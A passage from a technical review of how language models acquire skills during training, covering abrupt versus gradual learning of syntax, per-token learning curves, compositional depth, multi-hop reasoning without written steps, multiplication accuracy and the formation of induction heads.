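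This could explain a GPT-2 result in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026). Timkey and Linzen took four heads that normally link verbs to their subjects and forced them to attend to another noun. The model's average score fell only from 0.94 to 0.72, where 1 means it treats the real subject as the subject and 0 means it treats the other noun as the subject. They suggest that information about the subject may also be available elsewhere in the network, or that these heads are left over from an earlier stage of training. They couldn't test the second explanation because GPT-2 has no public training checkpoints.

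Other studies find abrupt gains without a drop in the average loss. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters and tested them on five types of BLiMP pair. They separated the pairs by whether the key phrase, such as "this sketch", had appeared word for word in the training text. In the 60-million-parameter model, accuracy reached 80% on the familiar phrases 100 to 900 steps before it did on the unfamiliar ones. The models apparently learned particular phrases before they could apply the rule more widely. Attention to the relevant earlier word increased mainly in a few heads, while the training loss fell smoothly. However, the team chose pairs on which accuracy rose within the first 2,000 steps, so the results don't show how common such rises are.

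Language models trained on Chinese also show sudden gains. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) reports that models improved little on most linguistic phenomena during the first 100 million tokens and drastically afterwards, though accuracy on many of them fell before it rose.

A sudden rise in average accuracy on BLiMP's grammatical tests doesn't mean that a model has acquired grammar all at once, because the average can hide large differences between tests. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) found that a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters ended training well below chance on some BLiMP contrasts, including one on which its accuracy had improved early on before declining. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests that models may rely on specific patterns or surface cues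 instead of a general agreement rule, since they do worse when another noun comes between subject and verb.

It is also unclear how much of this depends on attention. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared transformers with Mamba and RWKV, which carry information forward in other ways. Across more than 1,400 checkpoints, all of the models went through similar phases. Their predictions most closely matched the overall frequencies of words at first, then of word pairs, and then of longer sequences. Word frequency, the frequency of short sequences and similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' word probabilities.

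Michaelov and colleagues did not look for a transition in syntax. The 98% doesn't rule one out, because choosing between *is* and *are* affects only a small part of the total variation. Researchers could test Mamba and RWKV checkpoints on BLiMP. A sudden gain would show that grammar can appear abruptly without the attention heads that Chen and colleagues measured.

Autoregressive models also acquire some grammatical abilities suddenly, and in Pythia the attachment score jumps first, as in BERT. But these models have not clearly shown BERT's steep drop in average loss.

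Networks trained on the artificial language of Lubana and colleagues learned grammar before they learned which properties suit which entities. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) found a comparable order in the largest Pythia model, whose BLiMP accuracy levelled off well before the model learned what certain rare constructions mean. The random hierarchy model predicts that next-token predictors learn short-range structure before long-range structure, which agrees with the phases that Michaelov and colleagues observed. However, nobody has shown that the jump in BERT's syntactic attention consists of separate steps for successive levels of grammar.

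## Whether individual tokens of real text are learned in steps

Most of what a language model learns, unlike grammar, has no ready-made description, so researchers can't choose a skill in advance and track it. But they can record the loss on each token separately. If the smooth average loss curve is made up of many small jumps, those jumps should be visible in the curves for individual tokens.

### Ten million tokens at seven model sizes

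Michaud and colleagues made this check on seven Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that convert tokens into numbers and back. They recorded each model's loss on about 10 million tokens of test text. The average loss of the six smallest models fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083. They left the largest model out of this fit because it didn't follow the curve. The exponents for training steps were between 0.037 and 0.06, while the quanta model predicts 0.083/1.083, or 0.077.

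On some tokens, the loss stayed high up to a certain model size and dropped at the next. Most tokens improved at several sizes, a pattern the team calls polygenic. The model sizes are too far apart to show much about whether the drops are sudden, even apart from the noise in a single run per size. Each model is on average 2.6 times as large as the one before, so a loss that falls entirely between two neighbouring sizes could still have fallen gradually over that range.

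In the simplest version of the quanta model, every token has one of two losses, so the losses within one model should form two peaks, but the Pythia losses don't. Losses near zero are the most common, and larger models have more tokens there, but most of the average loss comes from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, which the models give a probability between about 3% and 0.1%. This is compatible with the theory if the losses before and after learning differ from quantum to quantum, but then the spread of losses no longer tests the theory.

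### Grouping tokens by gradient

The quanta model also predicts that if the exponent for parameters is 0.083, the share of tokens that use the quantum at rank $k$ should fall as $k^{-1.083}$. To test this, Michaud and colleagues needed a list of quanta, which they tried to extract from the smallest Pythia model.

Their method compares the tokens' gradients, the slopes of each token's loss with respect to the model's parameters. If a model uses the same internal mechanism for two predictions, their gradients should point in similar directions. The team took 10,000 tokens to which the model gave a probability above 90%, leaving out those it could have copied from earlier in the text. They measured the angle between each pair of gradients, then used a standard clustering algorithm to group the tokens.

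Many of the groups made sense. One contained different numbers that each continued a sequence. Most groups consisted largely of one repeated token, usually predicted for the same reason each time.

The team repeated the clustering with different numbers of groups, ranked the groups by size, and measured the slope along the outer edge of the curves. The slope was −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000, compared with the expected −1.08. They estimated the uncertainty to be 0.2 or more, so the two values are compatible.

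That is weak support, because a slope of −1.24 corresponds to a parameter exponent of 0.24, nearly three times the measured 0.083. To halve the reducible loss, a network would need 18 times as many quanta if the exponent were 0.24, but about 4,200 times as many if it were 0.083. The method also found a slope of −1.1 on multitask sparse parity, where the team knew the true slope was −1.4. The same error on text would put the real slope near −1.5, further from the prediction.

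The sample was small for this purpose, since a group at rank 1,000 can hold at most 10 of the 10,000 tokens. Because the team chose tokens with low losses, the groups come from the part of the text that contributes least to the average loss. The clustering used a single finished model, so it cannot show whether the model learned the skills suddenly.

### A learning time for every token

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens much more closely, in more than 110 training runs on a mixture of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. They studied all three axes:

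| Axis | Model size | Training data | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1.5 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens | One long run, plus two for comparison |
| Amount of data | 290 million | 1 to 35 billion tokens | 50 |
| Model size | About 400 million to 6 billion | 10 billion tokens | 60 |

For each token i in a fixed set of validation texts, they fitted an S-curve to the loss:

$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{after}} + \frac{\Delta_i}{1+e^{\lambda_i(t-\tau_i)}}$$

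Here t is the position along the axis, such as the number of training steps. The loss falls by $\Delta_i$ in total and is halfway down at $\tau_i$, which Wang and colleagues call the token's learning time. The constant $\lambda_i$ sets how steeply it falls. Nam and colleagues had derived a similar curve from gradient descent for parity tasks, but Wang and colleagues use it only as a convenient description of noisy data.

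The learning times of all the tokens form what the team calls the learning-time spectrum, $p(\tau)$. It approximately follows a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later on. To see how the spectrum relates to the average loss, they computed how fast each token's loss falls, shifted these curves so that their peaks coincided, and averaged them into a single pulse, g. If every token follows the same pulse at its own time, the average loss L falls at the rate

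$$-\frac{dL}{dt} \approx \int p(\tau)\,g(t-\tau)\,d\tau$$

For example, if 1% of tokens are learned within a certain thousand steps, and the loss on each falls by 0.8, the average loss falls by about 0.008 over those steps.

The rate calculated this way closely followed the measured rate on all three axes. In much smaller models, with 19 million parameters and four combinations of training text and tokenizer, the calculated rate accounted for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the measured rate.

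The average loss falls more slowly as training continues mainly because fewer tokens are being learned at any one time, not because tokens learned late improve less or more slowly than tokens learned early. An experiment on artificial arithmetic problems of ten different lengths supports this. With equal numbers of problems of each length, the average loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law, so the shape of the loss curve depended on the mix of difficulties.

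The order of learning also fits the toy models. The language model tended to learn frequent tokens before rare ones, as in the quanta model. It learned tokens it could predict from a short context before those that needed a long one, as in the random hierarchy model. On average, it learned tokens in books, papers and general web text first and tokens in code last.

### Gradual change also fits an S-curve

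The equation for the average loss doesn't require abrupt steps. It works as well with wide pulses as with narrow ones, if they have about the same shape. Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because averaging many noisy falling curves after lining them up at their steepest points always produces a peak in the middle.

The evidence for steps therefore has to come from the individual curves. Wang and colleagues show 50 of these, five from each tenth of the training period, each with a visible plateau before and after the drop in loss. But they chose these 50 for their strong signal. Other tokens were already improving when measurement began, had not finished improving when it ended, or never improved. The fit also allows for losses that rise, as when a model forgets something.

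In the arithmetic experiment, 5,955 of 10,000 test problems had a learning time within the recorded period in both of two runs with different mixtures of difficulty. Those problems were learned in a similar order in both runs (correlation 0.87). The other 4,045 give a rough idea of how many examples can fall outside the pattern.

The typical step on real text is also modest. The median fall in loss was 0.815, which multiplies the probability of the right token by about 2.3, for instance from 10% to 23%. This does not closely match the quanta model, in which a skill is either present or absent.

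An S-curve takes $4.4/\lambda$ to get from 10% to 90% of its fall, so at the median $\lambda$ of 0.313, a transition takes about 14 units of the horizontal axis. Wang and colleagues report the median without a unit, so we can't tell from it what share of the training run a typical transition takes.

The choice of axis matters too. Consider a loss that falls in proportion to $1/(1+t/\tau)$. On an ordinary time axis, it has no plateau at the start. It falls fastest at the very first step and then more and more slowly. But the same formula can be written as

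$$\frac{1}{1+t/\tau} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\ln t-\ln \tau}}$$

which is a perfect S-curve on a logarithmic axis. With $\tau$ = 10,000 steps, the loss has made 10% of its fall by step 1,100, half by step 10,000 and 90% by step 90,000. A plot with a logarithmic axis shows a plateau, a drop and another plateau, although nothing sudden happens at any point.

A logarithmic time axis can also make a gradual transition look abrupt. A transition that takes 14 units of time and is centred at 20 starts at 13 and ends at 27, so time roughly doubles from start to end. If the same transition is centred at 200, it runs from 193 to 207 and looks nearly vertical on a logarithmic axis.

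Wang and colleagues fit their curves to training steps rather than to the logarithm of steps, so their results also give some evidence on whether skills learned later take longer to rise, which they don't note. In the model with two weights multiplied together, a skill learned ten times as late takes ten times as long to rise. But Wang and colleagues' pulses have nearly the same shape at early and late learning times, and code, which had the latest average learning time, had the steepest transitions (median $\lambda$ of 0.358). This is closer to the Domino model, where every skill takes the same time. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a fit can't resolve an early drop that ends before the next checkpoint.

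*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) instead uses the logarithmic axis, counting doublings of the number of training steps, to measure when Pythia models learn individual facts. It predicts these times from how often sequences of one to three tokens occur in the training text, with errors of 0.77 to 0.96 doublings, or a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. An error of that size is several hundred steps for a fact learned at step 1,000 and tens of thousands of steps for one learned at step 100,000.

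Wang and colleagues compared the same tokens in three runs with different seeds and found that the loss dropped at similar times in all three, so the drops they display are unlikely to be noise from a single run. However, the comparison covers only selected tokens, and only across training steps. On the other two axes, each point comes from a different network, as in the Pythia analysis.

### Training on what the model is about to learn

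If learning times are a real property of the data, they should be useful for choosing training text. Wang and colleagues trained a 290-million-parameter model and estimated learning times for a billion tokens. They then ranked passages by the share of their tokens that the model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. When they resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the highest-ranked passages and fewer of the lowest-ranked, the validation loss fell 11% faster.

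This shows that learning times carry information about what a model can learn next, but it isn't evidence that tokens are learned in steps. In a second experiment, the team fitted a smooth power law to the loss on each passage and favoured the passages with the largest predicted improvement. This method assumed gradual learning and did equally well, making training about 12% faster.

The arithmetic problems allowed a more detailed test. The team resumed training from three points and moved 10 percentage points of the training mix from problems the model had learned long before to problems it was about to learn. The model then reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. The transitions on individual problems came earlier but did not become steeper.

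Extra problems from much later in the learning order helped little or not at all. Those problems may depend on skills the model did not yet have, in which case frequency alone would not determine when it learns them. But each test lasted only 10,000 steps, and a long plateau can hide slow progress, as it does for parities.

### Splitting the loss by direction

The loss on a token that draws on several skills may fall smoothly even if the network learns each skill abruptly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to separate each skill's contribution. Their method, POLCA, divides each change in a token's loss among different directions in parameter space.

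Suppose training moves the parameters from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$. The part of the change in the loss on token x that belongs to direction b is approximately

$$\langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\;\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

The first factor is the slope of the loss along b, and the second is how far training moved the parameters in that direction. If the slope is −2 and the movement is 0.1, this direction accounts for a 0.2 fall in the loss. POLCA adds a small correction for curvature. Summing these changes over training gives a separate loss curve for each token and direction.

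At regular intervals during the model's training, the team found the direction in which the average loss curved most sharply, leaving out any overlap with directions already chosen. They discarded directions along which the average loss rose over the whole of training. For each remaining direction, they excluded tokens whose loss along it had increased and grouped the rest by the shape of their loss curves.

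The researchers first tested POLCA on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add two three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require a carry from the column to the right. The researchers knew which digits these were but did not give the clustering algorithm that information.

| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in a group | Groups with a late breakthrough |
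|---|---|---|
| Loss on each token | 51% | 0% |
| Loss divided among individual parameters | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA with directions of sharpest curvature | 97% | 36% |

Grouping by the ordinary loss separated the digit positions but not the carries. With random numbers, nearly half of the tens and hundreds digits involve a carry, so 51% is little better than chance. The best POLCA group consisted almost entirely of carries and contained about 74% of them, not counting outliers. POLCA could look for a good group in 50 directions, but groups had to contain at least 150 tokens, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

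The evidence for sudden learning is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues locate breakthroughs with the formula that Chen and colleagues used for BERT, which finds a point of greatest acceleration even on a smooth curve. They count a group as having a hidden breakthrough if this point comes, on average, after step 1,000, by which time the overall loss has levelled off. The last column of the table therefore measures how late the acceleration came, and judging whether it was abrupt requires looking at the curves.

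The result also depends on the chosen directions. Random directions were nearly as good at finding carries but produced hardly any late breakthroughs. So the distinction between carries and other digits is fairly robust, but the breakthroughs are partly a product of how the method divides up the loss. A sharp fall in loss along one direction can coincide with an equally sharp rise along another, in which case the model's predictions don't change.

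The team then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens. Of the 26 directions that remained after filtering, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. One group was the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename something just mentioned moved the opposite way from the loss on similar phrases in lists. Some groups changed suddenly along their direction while their ordinary loss fell smoothly.

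The groups found in English text can't be checked against known skills, as groups in arithmetic can be checked against carries. Kangaslahti and colleagues labeled the groups automatically by part of speech and refined the labels by reading the ten most typical examples in each, so a label may describe those examples better than the rest of the group. The English results support the claim that tokens with similar grammar often share a pattern of change. This is more limited than the paper's conclusion that a breakthrough suggests a concept that a model either knows or doesn't, with little middle ground. The researchers acknowledge that a single direction may mix several concepts, and that the method will take substantial resources to apply to larger models because it needs frequent checkpoints.

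### Discrete skills or staggered smooth learning?

All three studies are also compatible with a rival account that has no discrete skills. In this account, the loss on every token falls gradually, but the start and duration of the fall vary between tokens. The average loss could still follow a power law, S-curves would fit many tokens well, and similar tokens would have similar curves. To distinguish this account from one with discrete skills, researchers need predictions that differ between the two.

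In an experiment with 64 parity tasks, Minniti and colleagues found that the fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the fall on a typical task. The same comparison for text would show how much narrower the transitions on individual tokens are than the fall in the average loss. It would need checkpoints close enough together to catch tokens partway through a transition, and it would have to test whether S-curves predict checkpoints left out of the fit better than equally simple gradual curves do. It should also allow for several steps per token, since the loss on a token that uses two skills should fall in two steps, which a single S-curve would smooth into one.

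Another test is to train the same model several times. If a skill is discrete and its timing varies by chance, then when the average loss across runs has fallen halfway, some runs should have the skill and others should lack it. If learning is gradual, most runs should have partly learned the skill. Michaud and colleagues propose a similar comparison for models of different sizes.

The discrete account also implies that tokens which use the same skill improve together, even when something shifts the timing. Wang and colleagues fit each token separately, so their analysis doesn't test this. POLCA doesn't test it either, because it groups tokens by how similar their curves are, which guarantees that they move together. A better test would start with a suspected skill, such as the use of "to" and "from" after an opening clause, and add training examples for only half of the contexts where it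 occurs. If one skill serves all of them, loss should drop earlier in the other half too.

Even clear steps on individual tokens would not establish sudden gains in capabilities. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that quanta extracted from a trained model often don't correspond to skills that people can interpret. Most capabilities also involve many tokens in many contexts, so whether a task improves suddenly depends on how close together in training the model learns those tokens. Researchers could measure this for existing benchmarks with fits like those of Wang and colleagues.

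## Number of steps in a task and when language models master it

If a network builds composite tasks from simpler ones, it should take longer to master tasks that require more operations in sequence. The number of these sequential operations is the task's compositional depth. Researchers can usually work out a task's depth in advance, but they can't work out the quanta behind it, so depth would be a convenient predictor of late and sudden gains.

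### The order of simple and composite tasks

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* tests an "implicit curriculum hypothesis", which holds that language models learn skills in a stable order and learn composite tasks no earlier than their parts. The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks. One composite task is to turn *run* into RUNNING, and another is to turn *hola* into *olleh*, which is "hello" backwards.

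They ran these tasks on public checkpoints of models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. In this study, a task's onset is the first checkpoint at which the model gets more than 80% of the answers exactly right. The order of onsets was similar across models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying and simple questions about pronouns came first, followed by changes of case, changes of word form, translation, and finally many harder tasks.

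In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them (a weak inversion), and in three it emerged before both (a strong inversion). All three strong inversions involved giving a first letter. That may be because some of these composites are easier than they look. To give the first letter of a word's French translation, a model needs only one correct letter, whereas the translation task requires the whole word.

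The 54 cases are weaker support than they seem. Twelve of the 38 composites require spelling the answer backwards, and the models scored close to zero on such tasks throughout training, so these composites could not have reached the threshold too early. The correlations have a similar problem, because tasks that a model never mastered are tied for last place in its ranking. If two models fail at the same tasks, their rankings partly match even though neither model learned those tasks.

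### Late but not necessarily sudden

A task with more steps reaches a fixed accuracy threshold later even if all progress is gradual. Suppose that accuracy on each operation rises in a straight line from 0 to 100% over a trillion tokens, and that operations succeed independently, so a chain's accuracy is the product of the accuracies of its operations. A single operation then reaches 80% after 800 billion tokens, a chain of two after 894 billion and a chain of four after 946 billion. This is the order the hypothesis predicts, but no accuracy has jumped suddenly, and the network has learned nothing beyond the single operations.

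The researchers also tried relative thresholds, defining the onset as the point where a model reaches half or 80% of its own best score on the task. The average correlation fell to 0.53 and 0.50, and for some pairs of models it was below 0.1. They prefer fixed thresholds because a model can pass a relative one while still performing poorly. A model whose best accuracy is 10%, for example, reaches the halfway mark at 5%. This objection is fair, but the drop also suggests that the models are similar partly in which tasks are harder for them, and only partly in when they learn them.

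The study can't show how sharp the gains were. It used about 20 checkpoints per model, an average of one every 50 billion tokens over a trillion tokens of training, so a rise that took 1 billion tokens could look the same as one that took 40 billion. Some tasks also had only 20 questions, so a single answer changed the score by five percentage points. Nearly all the composites chain two operations and a few chain three, so the study provides little evidence about how the onset depends on the number of steps.

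### Knowing the parts long before combining them

A task with only two steps can take a very long time to learn. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that define endings for made-up words. In one prompt, *big* adds "-or", *small* adds "-il", *one* adds "-um" and *many* adds "-nak". The prompt shows three of the four combinations on invented words, and the model has to produce the fourth, "big, many", for the word *wug*. The right answer is *wug-or-nak*. A model that copies the ending of the most similar example, "big, one", would answer *wug-or-um*.

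The team tracked this ability through the training of OLMo-2-7B. They also blocked the model's attention to parts of the prompt to find out which part influenced its choice between the two answers.

| Change in OLMo-2-7B | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| The word *many* influences the choice more than the similar example does | 336 to 630 billion |
| Picks the right answer from four options more often than chance | about 1.5 trillion |
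| Writes the right answer without options | about 3.6 trillion |

The model could copy the new word, recall each ending and reproduce the combinations in the prompt hundreds of billions of tokens before it picked the missing combination more often than chance. In terms of the earlier rough formula for composite tasks, most of the delay was therefore the time to combine the parts, which depth alone doesn't predict. The change was also slow, since the model reached the last stage after more than twice as many tokens as the stage before.

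Size did not predict success either. Among finished models, Pythia with 12 billion parameters still favored the copied answer, while Qwen3 with 1.7 billion favored the right one. Yang and colleagues also examined 16 other public training runs, 11 of which never met the criterion for success. Training directly on the task changed the order of events, so that accuracy rose during the shift in influence or before it. The long delay is thus a feature of ordinary pretraining, where this kind of combination helps predict few texts.

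### Training on chains of different lengths

To isolate the effect of the number of steps, researchers have to vary it and keep everything else as similar as possible. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on facts about fictional people, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on multi-hop questions, which chain two, three or four of these facts. The models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, and the test questions used combinations of facts that were not in the training data.

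In the larger of their two datasets, a question can start from any of 100 people and use any of 20 relations at each step:

| Steps | Possible questions | Training questions that gave over 80% accuracy | Accuracy with half as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | not tested |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 4.9% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 6.3% |

This is good evidence that models master multi-step tasks both late and suddenly as training data increases. Each additional step required about ten times as much data, and accuracy on four-step questions rose from 6.3% to 100% when the data doubled from 1 to 2 million questions.

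Questions with more steps needed more training data mainly because there were more possible combinations. When every four-step question used the same relation for its first step and the same one for its second, 20,000 training questions were enough, because there were only 40,000 possible questions, the same as for two steps. Models that started with two-step questions and moved on to longer ones also needed fewer four-step questions to learn four steps, 100,000 instead of 2 million. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped much less.

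An experiment in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe, 2025) fits this explanation. A small transformer learned a game in which potions change the properties of a stone. The eight possible stones correspond to the corners of a cube, and each potion turns a stone into one at an adjacent corner. The prompt listed the effects of all the single potions, and the model had to predict the result of two to five potions in a row. Accuracy rose in jumps separated by plateaus, but the jumps came at about the same time for every length. Saha and colleagues suspect that the cube structure is the reason. On a cube, any sequence of potions amounts to one of at most eight overall changes, so longer sequences don't keep adding outcomes to learn.

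Length did delay learning in the reverse task, where the prompt showed only the results of several potions in a row and the model had to infer the effect of one. The models that saw five-potion examples learned this last.

Depth can also mean the number of conclusions a network has to reach in sequence, each depending on the one before. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, built artificial worlds of 1,024 places where the order of two kinds of move doesn't matter, so going forward and then right leads to the same place as going right and then forward. They left some moves out of the training data. An omitted move has depth 1 if this rule and the known moves determine its result, depth 2 if working it out also requires the result of an omitted move of depth 1, and so on.

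| Depth of the unseen move | Training steps to half of final accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26,000 |
| 2 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 102,000 |
| 4 | 236,000 |
| 5 to 8 | 364,000 to 376,000 |

Because the threshold is relative (half of final accuracy), the delay isn't just a result of lower scores on deeper moves. The team also checked whether the networks depended on the intermediate conclusions. Only 3% of correct inferences came before the network had inferred everything they depended on, compared with 11% when the team shuffled which moves depended on which. Up to depth 4, these results are better evidence for learning in order of depth than the comparison of simple and composite tasks in language models. Beyond depth 4, the networks learn the moves at almost the same time.

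Language models can suddenly become able to do a single kind of multi-step task during training. In *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026), performance on one setting of a multi-hop task jumped after about 2,750 training steps, while a simple copying task took fewer than 250. When the training data mixed eight settings, performance didn't jump on any of them within the same number of steps. Each setting had far fewer examples in the mixture, so the comparison doesn't show whether performance would have jumped later.

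### What changes when a model writes out its steps

A transformer produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so if it has to answer immediately, the whole chain of operations has to fit into that pass. In the four-step model that Yao and colleagues examined, different layers handled different steps. Changing the internal activity related to the first person in the chain had the largest effect in the first layer. Changes related to the second person had an effect mainly in the second and third layers, and changes related to later people had an effect in deeper ones.

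They also proved that the number of layers L must grow with the number of steps k for some sets of relations, provided that the attention pattern doesn't depend on the person in the question:

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

Here p is the number of bits per value, d the width of the network and H the number of attention heads per layer. The bound grows in the right way but is far too low to matter in practice. With 16-bit values and the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, it requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million steps.

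*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) demonstrates the limit more directly with a network that can run the same layers several times before it answers. The network could follow a path of N links in a graph if it ran the layers at least N times, but with N − 1 runs its accuracy fell to chance. On nested logical expressions, however, the same kind of network did gradually worse as the expressions became deeper.

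Writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, removes much of this limit. Once a model has written down a result, every later pass can read it from the first layer onwards. A chain of ten operations becomes ten predictions of one operation each, so the maximum number of operations depends on the length of the text rather than the number of layers. Errors can still make long chains fail. By the product rule, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself completes 100 steps correctly 37% of the time.

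A model can gain an ability without further training by writing out its intermediate steps. Claims about when models master a task with a given number of sequential steps only make sense if they specify whether the model may do this.

But seeing intermediate steps during training can also keep a network from learning to combine steps internally. When Detkov and Thomson showed their networks every place along a path, the networks did no better than chance on unseen moves. When they hid the intermediate places, accuracy on moves of depth 1 rose to about 95%. With those places visible, a network can predict each move separately without learning how moves combine.

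### Multiplication since 2023

An influential early study, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), concluded that transformers might be unable to perform long chains of operations at all. It represented each problem as a graph of intermediate results and defined the problem's reasoning depth as the longest path from the inputs to the answer. For example, to calculate 7 × 49 by hand, we multiply 7 by 9 to get 63, carry the 6, add it to 7 × 4 to get 34, and write the 3 at the end to get 343. The longest path goes through 63, 6, 34 and 343. Calculating 7 × 4 adds work but doesn't increase the depth, because we could do it at the same time as 7 × 9.

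GPT-4 got 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right, and accuracy fell to nearly zero for larger problems. Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included the written steps. They argued that errors build up exponentially along a chain of steps and that transformers may be inherently limited on multi-step tasks.

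Later models have overcome most of these failures. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing any steps, although five-digit ones were still out of reach that way in July. Written steps make a large difference on harder problems, as the multiplication scores in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) show:

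| Model | Little or no written reasoning | Maximum written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% |

Accuracy still falls as problems get longer. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found this even for addition in GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most models it tested made a noticeable number of mistakes with 20-digit numbers. The exception was a version of Gemini that could run code and usually wrote a short program to do the addition. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the lengths at which they failed are probably out of date.

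Accuracy declines gradually with length in small models that answer directly. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested several such models in *Close enough?*, including Google's Gemma 4 E2B. The last column below shows how accurate each single-digit product would have to be if these products were the only steps and failed independently.

| Digits | Single-digit products | Accuracy | Implied accuracy per product |
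|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 40% | 80% |
| 2 × 3 | 6 | 18% | 75% |
| 2 × 4 | 8 | 11.6% | 76% |
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 2.6% | 67% |
| 3 × 4 | 12 | 0.8% | 67% |

The product rule explains much of the fall, but the model does worse on the largest problems than it would if its accuracy per product were constant. Carrying may be one reason. Bolton and colleagues found that for numbers of the same length, accuracy fell as more columns required a carry. They couldn't tell whether this held at the largest size, because too few of those problems had no carries. Carries make the chain deeper without adding digits, so this is some evidence that depth matters separately from length.

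Progress also looks steady as models get larger. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) reports that larger models in the Qwen2.5 family tend to be more accurate at multiplication and can reach larger problems before making their first mistake.

### Multi-hop questions without written steps

On questions about real facts, models can now handle more steps in one pass than they used to. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models on questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Greenblatt chose questions for which guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

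| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance, a sharper fall than the product rule implies. Gemini's 34% on three-step questions corresponds to about 70% per step, which would give 24% on four. The models may have had too few layers for four steps, but the questions at each length also drew on different facts, which could explain some of the fall.

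A lack of layers can't fully explain the errors on shorter questions. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which are irrelevant to the question. Without these numbers, Gemini scored 46% on two-step questions and 18% on three-step questions. The extra tokens give a model more room for parallel calculations, but they don't lengthen the chain of layers that leads to the answer.

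How a model learned a fact also matters. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models that had learned two invented facts through further training could not combine them without writing out the steps, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. As in the experiments with made-up word endings, a model could know both parts and still fail to combine them.

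The models in Greenblatt's comparison come from different companies and differ in much more than size, so their scores can't show whether multi-hop ability appeared suddenly. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers models from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, using 43 benchmarks that the models answer without writing out their reasoning. The newest models succeed half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and this length has doubled roughly every year. The trend is steady, but an average over so many benchmarks, like a smooth loss curve, can hide sudden gains on individual tasks.

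## Variation between random seeds and the learning of attention patterns

Networks trained on the same data with different random seeds often acquire a capability at noticeably different times. Most data-based models don't account for this variation, because they predict the onset from how often a skill helps, how densely facts are linked or how deep a rule lies in a grammar, and these are the same for every seed. Much of the variation seems to come from how hard it is for a transformer to learn which tokens to attend to.

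### Induction heads

Induction heads are the attention heads that let a language model continue repeated text, and each depends on a head in an earlier layer. Suppose the name "Dursleys" is split into the tokens *D*, *urs* and *leys*, and appears twice in a text. The earlier head copies information from each token to the next, so the first *leys* carries a record that *urs* came before it. At the second *urs*, the induction head uses this record to attend to the first *leys*, and makes *leys* more likely as the next token.

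Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked these heads during the training of transformers of many sizes. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. While the induction heads were forming, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable late in the text as near the start.

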